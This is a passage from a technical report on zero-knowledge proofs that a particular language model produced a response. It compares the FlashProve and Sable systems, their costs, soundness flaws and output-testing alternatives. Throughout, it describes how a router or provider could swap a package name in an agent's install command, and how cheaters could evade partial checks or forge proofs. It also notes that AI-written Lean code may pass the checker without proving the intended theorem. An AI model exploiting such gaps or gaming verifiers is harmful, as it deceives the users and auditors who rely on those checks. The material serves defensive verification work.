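Solberg prevents this by calculating the random seed from the client's nonce, the commitment, the prompt and the settings. The provider could still refuse requests until a nonce gave the answer it wanted, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

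FlashProve does not check random sampling, according to Solberg's comparison of the two systems. By default, each proof covers a single token and shows that it was the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A reply that the provider has cut short also passes, because it is checked as a shorter reply. Clients therefore need to know which setting a provider uses before they treat a FlashProve proof as covering a whole tool call.

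### The model proved and the model served

A proof about a model's integer version is direct evidence about a response only if that version produced the response. In tests on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

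If these differences occurred independently at a rate of 6.8% per token, the two versions would generate the same 100-token answer less than once in a thousand times. The true match rate is probably higher, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to the next word in their own text than to the next word in an encyclopedia. Even so, a provider that runs the original model and then tries to prove its answers with the integer version will often fail.

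Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model. The loss of quality appears to be small. On two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A provider would still have to replace its fastest serving software, and customers would receive slightly different answers.

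Song instead keeps the floating-point model. The provider records its calculations while answering, and the proof checks a random sample of them, allowing for normal rounding errors. This would suit existing services much better, but the guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass.

Changing `lodash` to `lodahs` takes only a token or two, and Song excludes changes that small from what the proof protects against. A stricter limit of 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and would still allow the swap. The design can expose a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, but not an intruder at the provider who edits one command before the proof is made. A router further along the path could not make the same edit undetected.

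Even an honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Solberg's integer model has no defined output if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so the prover has to stop. The client can rerun the calculation to confirm the reason if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the client can't tell an honest failure from an attempt to hide a substitution. Song adds that failures can leak information, because they depend on hidden values inside the model.

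### Proving a finished response in one pass

A model generates a response one token at a time, reading all the preceding text before each one. Proving each of these steps separately would be very wasteful. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 20, the proofs would cover 100 positions for the first token, 101 for the second and so on, or 2,190 in total.

Once the response is complete, the provider can prove it in a single pass. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens, so later tokens don't affect the calculations for earlier ones. The provider feeds in the prompt and the response together, and the model's scores at each position are the same as they were during generation. The proof shows that each token follows from the scores before it. The single pass covers 119 positions instead of 2,190. The last token isn't counted because the model never has to process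 it.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an agent's whole transcript, including several model responses and the results of tool calls.

The provider can also process several requests together. FlashProve does this after the responses are finished and gives each client a separate proof (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Solberg's system can combine several sequences in one proof, but whoever checks it needs to see all the prompts and responses. A provider that combined different customers' requests this way would reveal each customer's prompts and responses to the others.

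### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward step among many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, every layer has 128 experts and each token goes through eight. Llama 4 Maverick, the model Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has about 400 billion parameters, but Pogorelec reports that the prover only has to work with the roughly 17 billion active for a given token.

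The provider also has to prove that it used the right experts. In Solberg's version, a small matrix product gives each expert a score, and the proof shows that the eight chosen experts had the highest scores. Without this proof, the provider could send a token through experts that the model would not have chosen.

A mixture-of-experts model can reduce proving time by much less than it reduces the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as the dense model Qwen3-32B, yet Solberg's prover needed only 30% less time for it. Different tokens in a sequence use different experts, and the provider still has to prove attention and all the other steps.

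### What the client still has to check

The guarantee depends entirely on whether the commitment is to the right weights. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing the commitment. If they are secret, an auditor who tested the model has to compute the commitment from the tested weights or confirm that it matches them. Otherwise, a provider could submit one model for testing and commit to another. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof also does not establish how much computation the provider did, because a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a small one.

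Like a signature, a proof does not show that the answer is true or safe. Similarly, the method of Wang, Lou and colleagues can link the result an agent receives from a tool to the website or program that produced it, but the website may be wrong.

The client must also build the statement from its own data. Solberg's proof covers token numbers, so the client has to convert its prompt into tokens itself and see any system prompt that the provider added. If the provider hid extra instructions in front of the prompt, the proof would be about a different input and the client would reject it. Song allows the provider to keep such prompts secret if it commits to them beforehand.

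The client also has to check the proof against the command it is about to run. For example, a router could change `lodash` to `lodahs` in the visible response but forward the original tokens and proof in a separate field. If the client checks the proof against those tokens, the proof passes, and the agent then runs the altered command. The client could prevent this by decoding the verified tokens and giving the agent only the resulting text.

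This is harder for tool calls, because model services usually convert the model's raw text into structured fields before sending it. If the proof is about tokens, the client has to repeat that conversion exactly. Song's statement covers the finished response, including its tool calls, so the client doesn't have to repeat the conversion.

The agent also has to wait for the proof before acting on a response. All these systems finish the proof after the response, so an agent that runs `npm install lodahs` as soon as the command arrives may have installed the attacker's package before the client has a proof to check.

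## Benchmarks of what the proofs cost

Waiting for a proof from Anthropic's FlashProve before running `npm install lodash` would delay the developer's agent by at least 75 seconds, even if the provider proved her request first. Two years earlier, a leading prover needed more than 13 minutes for a much smaller model. Published speeds are hard to compare because the tests use different models, hardware and lengths of text, and the proofs cover different parts of the response.

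### From GPT-2 to 13 billion parameters

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM in 2024. According to the comparison in Solberg's paper, its largest test took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The test ran on an A100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but a provider does this only once per model.

Qu and colleagues' zkGPT followed in 2025 and produced a proof for GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, without a GPU. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as zkLLM's largest model. Solberg points out that the zkGPT result doesn't include a token count, so nobody can calculate its speed per token. The count could matter a lot, since Sanjaya and colleagues needed 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens with the same prover on another machine.

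Several groups have since reported faster provers, mostly for small models. DeepProve, from Gailly and colleagues, proves 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Google's Gemma 3. zkAgent, from Wang, Lou and colleagues, takes 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token agent transcript, or about three and a half minutes in total.

Some headline numbers cover only part of the work. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey posted on GitHub, lists a verification time of 24 milliseconds for a system called NanoZK, but that is the time for one layer. A client would have to check every layer, so verifying a 64-layer model would take about a second and a half.

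Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. Attestable describes its benchmarks for Google's Gemma 4 31B more modestly, as alpha results from a single Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100. It expects to remove two current limits, a maximum text length of 16,000 tokens and the use of integers in matrix products. noze is also cautious about a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core, because the preprint doesn't describe how the test was run.

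### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

FlashProve is the first of these systems to prove a very large model at a useful speed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than on Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, more than 5,000 times as fast, although some of the difference may come from hardware.

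The team started from a third-party version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it into an integer calculation with lookup tables. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes.

Maverick's 400.7 billion weights take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, far more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100. FlashProve therefore keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. The machine needs about 290 GB of main memory, according to Pogorelec. A provider could easily rent such a machine, an advantage over designs that need a whole rack of GPUs.

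The speed of 110 tokens per second depends on proving 24 requests together. Razzaq quotes the project's performance guide, which lists 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. The gain probably comes largely from sharing the work of loading and processing the weights. A batch of 64 reaches only 123.31 tokens per second and, according to the guide, is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

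Each proof is 18.78 MB, more than 4,000 times the size of the text of a 1,024-token request, which is about 4 KB. The client also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once. FlashProve's proofs are much larger than zkLLM's because it uses hash-based commitments, which should withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. zkLLM uses a commitment based on elliptic curves, which such a computer could break.

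Press reports differ on how long the client needs to check a proof. Constantin gives about 17 seconds "on an ordinary CPU". Pogorelec and Razzaq both report that this is the time with 24 threads (streams of instructions running at once), and that one thread takes about 21 seconds. The difference is small, so someone with a cheap laptop would hardly shorten the check by buying a bigger machine.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

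FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the prover processes, but each proof by default checks only one token. The optional check on every token of a reply is looser, so a dishonest provider has some freedom to choose among high-scoring tokens.

The prompt and response together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a short question and answer. A coding agent's instructions and tool list often exceed that limit before the developer types anything.

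A commitment can also serve only a limited number of batches, at most 688,127 according to Solberg, because FlashProve hides the weights. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which matches the roughly 16 million in press reports. A single H100 would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a provider running 1,000 H100s would need a new commitment every two days. Proving urgent requests one at a time would use up the commitment faster, because each would count as a batch. Making a new commitment takes only 39 minutes, but an auditor would have to confirm each time that it is for the same weights the auditor tested.

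### Fifty times, ninety times or two hundred

Prover overhead is the computing needed to make a proof divided by the computing needed to run the model normally. FlashProve's overhead is about 72, rising to about 94 at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is Maverick running on eight H100s with the serving software vLLM and 8-bit weights, and the comparison counts time per GPU.

Song adds that the baseline covers only prefill, the pass in which a model reads a prompt all at once. Prefill uses a GPU much more efficiently than generating a response one token at a time. A provider whose customers ask for long responses spends much of its GPU time on generation, so proofs would increase its total bill by less than 72 times.

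Solberg's measurements of Sable show how much the choice of baseline matters. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, 16 of which the model generated. That is:

- 50 times as long as the same work takes on Solberg's own software for the integer model;
- about 90 times as long as it takes on SGLang, a faster serving program, with 8-bit floating-point numbers;
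- about 200 times as long as SGLang takes for the prefill alone.

All of these describe the same proof. The last comes closest to FlashProve's way of measuring, though the models and hardware differ.

A slow baseline can also make a prover's overhead look low. Solberg reports an overhead of only 17 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly because the integer software is slow to generate text from this model, taking a fifth of a second per token. The overhead is 41 when measured against prefill alone on the same software.

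None of these ratios includes the speed and accuracy that the provider loses by serving an integer model. On the 4,096-token example, Solberg's integer software took 1.86 seconds, compared with about 1.06 for SGLang. Qwen2.5-32B answered 83.2% of MMLU's questions correctly in its original form and 81.8% in integer form, while the 8-bit version that providers might otherwise use scored 83.0%. A provider would have to accept these losses on every response it might later want to prove, even if nobody asks for a proof.

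### Longer texts, larger proofs

Sable handles much longer texts than FlashProve. Solberg ran it on the server version of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory, and proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving times vary little between runs (three runs at 4,096 tokens differed by only 0.03 seconds) and don't depend on the text's content. They exclude about 24 minutes of setup the first time someone runs Sable on a new machine.

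Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together took 253 seconds, while proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds. The single sequence took longer because in attention the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a sequence four times as long needs sixteen times as many comparisons.

Sable's proofs are far too large to send with ordinary responses. The smallest in the table below is 111 MB. Solberg wants to shrink them by proving that the verifier accepted the large proof, a technique called recursion, and estimates that this would add about 10% to the proving time. Only one part of the recursive system exists so far, and the layers that would hide the weights don't exist yet.

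| System and model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 13 billion | A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | – | – | One pass through the model, with approximated functions |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 124 million | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | One pass through the model |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion (16.2 billion active) | H100 | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | One token per request by default |
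| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 18.8 s on one core | Every generated token, sampling and stopping |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 362 MB | 40.2 s on one core | Same |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion (3.3 billion active) | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 111 MB | 20.2 s on one core | Same |

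A dash marks a figure that Solberg's comparison leaves out.

The three Sable rows are directly comparable, since they come from the same prover on the same GPU. FlashProve can be compared with the two Qwen2.5 rows only after dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and active parameters. For FlashProve the calculation is:

```
223 s ÷ (24 × 1,024 tokens × 16.15 billion parameters)
    = 0.56 trillionths of a second
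```

Sable's results for Qwen2.5-32B, including the batch of four, range from 0.48 to 0.75 on the same scale, so the two provers are about equally fast. The two GPUs are also roughly equal for this work under Solberg's cost model. But FlashProve does extra work to hide the weights, and Sable has more attention to process because its sequences are longer.

zkLLM comes out at 30.2 on this scale, which is 40 to 64 times slower than Sable. Hardware explains part of the improvement, because Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 and runs them faster. Smaller numbers probably explain much of the rest. Sable's arithmetic uses 31-bit numbers and FlashProve's uses 64-bit ones, while zkLLM's numbers are about 255 bits long. The zkGPT row can't be compared with any of the others, because the number of tokens is missing.

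Sable takes nine times as long per active parameter for the mixture-of-experts model in the last row as for Qwen2.5-32B at the same length. FlashProve evidently handles this kind of model much better.

Song's system proves only a random sample of the calculations, but so far it hasn't needed much less computation than the other systems. It used 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its verifier is much faster than the others, taking about 10 milliseconds to check an 8 MB proof.

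### The price of proving one request

Suppose a provider uses FlashProve for a request of 1,024 tokens, in a full batch of 24. Solberg cites a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the RTX PRO 6000. An H100 may cost more, but the same price gives a rough idea:

```
GPU time:  223 s ÷ 24                = 9.3 s
Price:     9.3 s × $2.50 ÷ 3,600 s   = $0.0065
```

The proof therefore costs about two-thirds of a cent. Each additional dollar in the hourly GPU price adds about a quarter of a cent. If the provider proves the request alone because the client is in a hurry, the GPU time rises to 59 seconds and the cost to about 4 cents.

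These amounts are small for a single important answer but large compared with the cost of running the model. An overhead of 72 implies that reading the same 1,024 tokens takes only 0.13 seconds of GPU time, which costs about a hundredth of a cent.

With FlashProve's default setting, the two-thirds of a cent also pays for checking only one token. If the tool call that installs `lodash` is 20 tokens long and the client wants the strict check on all of them, the provider would have to make 20 proofs. Assuming each proof costs the same, this would take about three minutes of GPU time and cost 13 cents. The optional setting avoids this by checking the whole reply in one proof, but with the looser standard.

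Sable checks every token of the response, and Solberg calculates that this costs 6.4 cents for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. In a batch of four, the cost falls to 4.4 cents per sequence, or 1.1 cents per 1,024 tokens. A sequence of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

Proving a million requests a day with FlashProve would take about 108 H100s running all the time. At $2.50 an hour each, they would cost roughly $6,500 a day. The provider would also have to send out almost 19 terabytes of proofs every day, and store them if it wanted to keep them as evidence. An AI company could afford this for customers with the most sensitive work, but probably not for everyone who uses a chatbot.

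### How long an agent would have to wait

Delay is a more serious obstacle than price for agents. In a batch of 24, proving averages 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request, but all 24 requests finish together after about 223 seconds. Proving a request alone takes 59 seconds, and the client then needs 17 to 21 seconds to check the proof. An agent that made 50 tool calls and waited to receive and check a proof each time would wait more than an hour in total, whereas checking 50 signatures takes a fraction of a second.

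More hardware could shorten the proving time. zkComposer's method of splitting the calculation into pieces would let a provider spread one proof over many GPUs, with about the same total computation if the splitting added little work. But this would not reduce the client's 17 seconds. A faster verifier would help more, and one seems possible. Solberg found that Sable spends most of its 18.8 seconds of verification running Python code and reading data through it, and estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take only a few seconds.

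The provider could instead prove the agent's whole transcript once at the end, as zkAgent does. That would take much less computation than proving each response separately, because each separate proof would have to cover everything the agent had already sent and received. But the developer would learn of an altered command only after her laptop had run it.

Many of the uses Anthropic has in mind are not this urgent. Razzaq lists them as confirming that hardware is running inference, detecting tampered servers within an AI company, verifying where a text came from, and checking that a provider serves only approved models. Someone investigating a server could easily wait four minutes for a proof, so the 1,024-token limit matters more than the delay for these uses.

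### The distance to a working service

The software is unusually open for such new research. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's prover, two verifiers, protocol specification and formal proofs are all on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Maverick's weights are a separate download. Sable's code, including the scripts behind each measurement, is public under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Anyone with the right GPU can therefore repeat these benchmarks, which makes them much better evidence than a company's press release. Song has also published code for the sampled system.

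FlashProve and Sable both appeared in November 2026, so neither has a record of maintenance, and a bank could not yet rely on anyone to repair a fault quickly. Constantin reports that Anthropic describes its own work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". DeepProve has been public for longer, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, still advises readers to treat it and similar industry systems as "early-stage infrastructure" and not as a replacement for ordinary high-volume serving.

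Context length is now a much bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. FlashProve can prove a model with 400 billion parameters on one GPU. But the longest sequence in Sable's tests was 16,384 tokens, about the same as Attestable's limit, and a test with 32,000 tokens ran out of GPU memory. Coding agents often work with 100,000 tokens or more.

Sable's measurements allow a rough estimate for a sequence of 131,072 tokens, eight times its longest test. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the 398 seconds. Attention would take 64 times as long, and the rest 8 times as long:

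```
199 s × 64 + 199 s × 8 = 14,328 s
```

That is about four hours on one GPU, or $10 at the same rental price, assuming someone solves the memory problem first. The estimate is for a model with 32 billion parameters. Larger models would take longer unless, like Maverick, they use only some of their weights for each token.

Each of these provers also has to be adapted to the design of the model it proves. Sable's original design covered Qwen2.5, and Solberg had to extend it to prove the Qwen3 models, which differ in a normalisation step and in their use of experts. The companies behind the leading closed models would have to adapt a prover themselves, because they don't publish their models' designs in enough detail for outsiders to do it.

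## Audits and formal verification of the proof systems

A soundness flaw lets a dishonest provider prove a false statement. It can go unnoticed for years because the client's software reports success just as it would for an honest proof. A slow prover is easier to notice, since it delays answers and raises the bill. With a soundness flaw, the developer's laptop could wrongly confirm that the committed model had produced the command containing `lodahs`, and she would then have less reason to look closely at the command than if she had received no proof.

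A forgery is especially hard to catch when the model's weights are secret, because a suspicious client can't rerun a few requests and compare the answers, as it could with public weights.

The error probabilities that designers publish do not include the risk of a mistake in the verifier's code. For a 32-layer model, Wang (2026) calculates in *NanoZK* that a cheater's chance of getting past a correct verifier is at most 102 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The chance that the code contains a mistake is surely much higher, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

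### Values missing from the hash

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider gets its random values by hashing its own messages, and developers have repeatedly left out values that the hash should include. If the hash in the earlier matrix example left out C, the provider would know r before choosing C and could use the false row of 48 and 47. In a row of 5,120 numbers, it could freely choose all but one.

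In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed this kind of mistake in several proof systems and named it Frozen Heart. The mistake allowed attackers to forge proofs of random statements. In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) surveyed open-source code to see how often implementations fall short of their theoretical security, and found 36 weak implementations of 12 proof systems. One of these systems, Spartan, relies on the sum-check protocol, as many inference provers do.

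Auditors have also found a subtler version of this flaw in a verifier already in use. The verifier left the prover's evidence about the committed data out of the hash that produced its last random value. A dishonest prover could therefore forge a proof for any public input, which for a language model would include the prompt and the response.

Once someone has found the mistake, developers can easily fix it by adding the missing values to the hash. But this changes the random values, so old proofs no longer verify and the provider has to regenerate them.

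### A forgery without a coding mistake

In 2025 the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov forged proofs in a standard protocol based on GKR, the layer-by-layer method that zkGPT also uses, even though the protocol hashed everything it should. Security proofs for such protocols treat the hash as an ideal random function. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains that this idealisation can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

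A real hash function is a short program, so an attacker can put a copy of it inside the computation being proved. That computation can then calculate the random point the verifier will check. It produces an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point, so the verifier accepts the false claim. This is similar to how the row with 48 and 47 agrees with the correct row at r = (3, 5).

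The researchers showed that an attacker can take any program and any output, rewrite the program without changing its behavior, and then falsely prove that it gives that output. A client who only tested the rewritten program would find nothing wrong with it.

This attack doesn't depend on a missing value, so developers can't prevent it by adding one. They can choose a hash that is too complex for the proven program to compute, or prevent the prover from choosing the program. The second defense is already largely in place when a client checks a language model's response, because the model's design is public and fixed. The provider still chooses the weights, which can make a network carry out simple programs. However, fitting a whole hash function into a standard transformer would be difficult, and nobody appears to have done it. The attack is a greater danger to general-purpose systems in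 which the prover supplies the code.

### Forgeries against inference provers

Nobody appears to have published a forged proof for a language model in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because FlashProve and Sable are new and no large service relies on either, so attackers have had little time to forge proofs and little to gain from it.

A proof system for a transformer also needs many conditions, any of which a developer could leave out. In the earlier square-root check, 7² ≤ 50 < 8², a developer might forget to require 50 < 8². The provider could then use 3 instead of 7 and change everything the model calculates afterwards. Ordinary tests would miss this because all honest proofs still pass, so someone has to try to make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

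### What Lean checks in FlashProve

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

The Lean proofs cover FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, as well as one of its two verifiers, which the team wrote in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the proofs establish that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow and serves as a reference. Clients normally use the faster C++ verifier, which gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof.

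| Part of FlashProve | What the Lean proofs establish | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | The hash function and the wording of the theorems |
| Lean verifier | It accepts only what the soundness theorem covers | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
| C++ verifier | Nothing directly | The code, its compiler and the tests |
| Description of the model | Nothing about the model actually running | That the formal description matches it |
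| Prover | Nothing | That the code keeps the weights secret |

The provider, rather than the client, bears most of the risk from the prover's lack of formal checks. A faulty prover may produce proofs that fail verification, or may leak information about the weights, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

The C++ verifier matters much more. Its agreement with the Lean verifier on test proofs is good evidence that it works correctly in ordinary use, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that only the C++ verifier accepts. A client could also run the Lean verifier before acting on the most important responses it receives.

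The hash function's security remains an assumption whatever the team proves in Lean. Razzaq notes that Starknet, a blockchain network, uses proofs from the same hash-based family. Experience with that family is some evidence for the general approach, though not for FlashProve's code. The team aimed for 128-bit security, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. Forging a proof would then be far beyond the capacity of any computer, provided the hash behaves as expected and the software is correct.

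### Whether the theorem describes the real system

FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean, and running code. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them, and the team provides an interactive visualiser to help.

The formal description of the model deserves the same attention. If it left out a normalisation step, the theorem could be true of the description but not of the model actually in use. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point about formal verification in general, arguing that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification services, but the argument is sound.

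A programmer who followed only NanoZK's simplified main algorithm could build an insecure system from a secure design. In that algorithm, the provider computes a SHA-256 hash of each layer's data outside the proof. The hash alone would not stop the provider from finishing one layer with one set of numbers and starting the next with another. The full version in Wang's appendix prevents this with a second commitment, which each layer's proof has to open.

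Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, has also used Claude and Lean to check VEIL, a method of adding zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the work gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments that outside experts had not reviewed, and Dalal does not consider the Lean check a suitable substitute for a thorough review. A Lean check would not replace a thorough review of FlashProve either, and no outside firm appears to have published an audit of it.

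Google DeepMind has narrowed the gap between theorem and software much further for other software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the machine code that the processor executes, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Nobody appears to have done this for FlashProve's C++ verifier, but it no longer looks impractical.

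### How far to trust Lean itself

Lean's kernel is also software, and in August 2026 its developers wrote two reports on soundness bugs, which can make the kernel accept a proof of something false. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents have become very effective at finding these bugs.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four in Lean and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the new kernel is not completely independent of it. The developers then made a version in Rust because they considered Lean's compiler and runtime the most likely places for remaining bugs. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

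These extra kernels can recheck the theorems about FlashProve's Lean verifier, but they can't check the compiler that turns the verifier into a running program. For most clients, a kernel bug is a smaller concern than a misstated theorem, because an honest team would hit the bug only by accident but could easily leave a condition out of a theorem.

The risk is greater when AI has written the Lean code, because a model may find a shortcut that passes the checker without proving the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing such code before relying on it. Its main example is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. In many cases, nobody had yet tested that code systematically. Xena still considers Lean code an important sign that a result is correct, and OpenAI has had to retract three of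 the papers that had none.

### Proofs that cover only part of the calculation

A client can also lose soundness by not checking every proof. NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer, and an auditor could save time by checking only some of them, but Wang writes that "full soundness still requires verifying every layer".

One unchecked layer can be enough to change a command. Suppose a provider runs the model honestly up to the last layer, then makes up that layer's output so that `lodahs` gets the highest score. The proofs for all the earlier layers would still pass, and only a proof of the last layer would expose the swap.

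Wang suggests checking the layers that affect the model's output most. In a test on three models, choosing half of the layers this way covered 62% to 86% of the layers' total sensitivity to small disturbances, compared with 51% to 79% for a random half. These percentages are not the probability of catching a cheat.

The provider has the weights, so it can compute the same ranking and cheat in a low-ranked layer. Wang therefore requires the auditor to keep the choice of layers secret or accept that cheating will be detected only some of the time. If the auditor checks a random half of the layers and the provider cheats in one, each check has a 50% chance of catching it. A provider that cheats every time would escape ten independent checks about one time in a thousand. An attacker who needs to alter only one tool call would still succeed half of the time.

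FlashProve has a different gap: by default, it checks only one output token and leaves the rest of the reply unchecked. According to 孙, its developers also tested proofs that check every token and measured no difference in proving time. A provider that offers only the default therefore can't cite extra computation as the reason.

### Proof systems that outsiders cannot inspect

Attestable claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers. As of 12 August 2026, it had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, according to noze. It had also released nothing that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks. It is unclear whether Attestable has named the system since.

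The missing details included the number of queries, which are the random positions at which the verifier checks the encoded data. Suppose each query has a one in two chance of missing a false encoding. With 100 queries, the chance that all of them miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 20, it is about one in a million, so a dishonest provider could try a million versions in private to find one that passes. Both systems would be called zero-knowledge proofs and would verify honest proofs equally well.

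Attestable's secrecy means that clients can't tell whether its system is sound, and that the researchers most likely to find a flaw can't examine it. The system may still be sound, and Attestable may have good commercial reasons for secrecy.

### Questions for a buyer

A hospital or bank considering one of these systems should ask the provider:

- Which tokens, layers and sampling choices does each proof cover, and does it include tool calls?
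- Where can outsiders read the full protocol, including the number of queries and the calculation of the soundness error?
- Who outside the company has audited the verifier, and has its code changed since?
- Did the auditors try to forge proofs, or only confirm that honest ones pass?
- If the provider advertises formal proofs, who has compared the theorems with the running code and the served model?
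- If someone finds a flaw, how soon will customers hear about it, and has the provider kept enough data to prove past responses again?

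## Comparisons with output tests, sampled checks and secure hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow, but clients can already get evidence about which model answered in other ways. A tester can compare a service's answers with the real model's, rerun responses on a trusted copy, or check random parts of the computation. The provider can also run the model on a chip that reports what code it loaded. These methods all take much less computation than a full proof, but they give weaker evidence or require the client to trust someone else.

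### Comparing a service's answers with the real model's

Output tests need only ordinary answers, so a provider doesn't have to cooperate. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed one of the best known, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the formula for the difference between the two sets:

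```
MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]
```

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the suspect service, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose a prompt asks for a number between 1 and 10. The real model answers 7 80% of the time and 3 the other 20%, while a cheaper model gives each answer half of the time. Two answers from the real model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the cheaper model, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the suspect service ran the real model, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the difference would be zero.

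With a limited number of answers, the difference between the two sets is rarely zero, even for an honest service. The tester therefore shuffles the sets together many times, recalculates the difference each time, and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the original. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights.

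Fingerprinting, which Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs, compares a service with several known models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five simple questions, each asking the model to pick from a set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers ask the official service each question 1,000 times and store the results. They then ask the suspect router each question 50 times and test whether its answers follow the same pattern.

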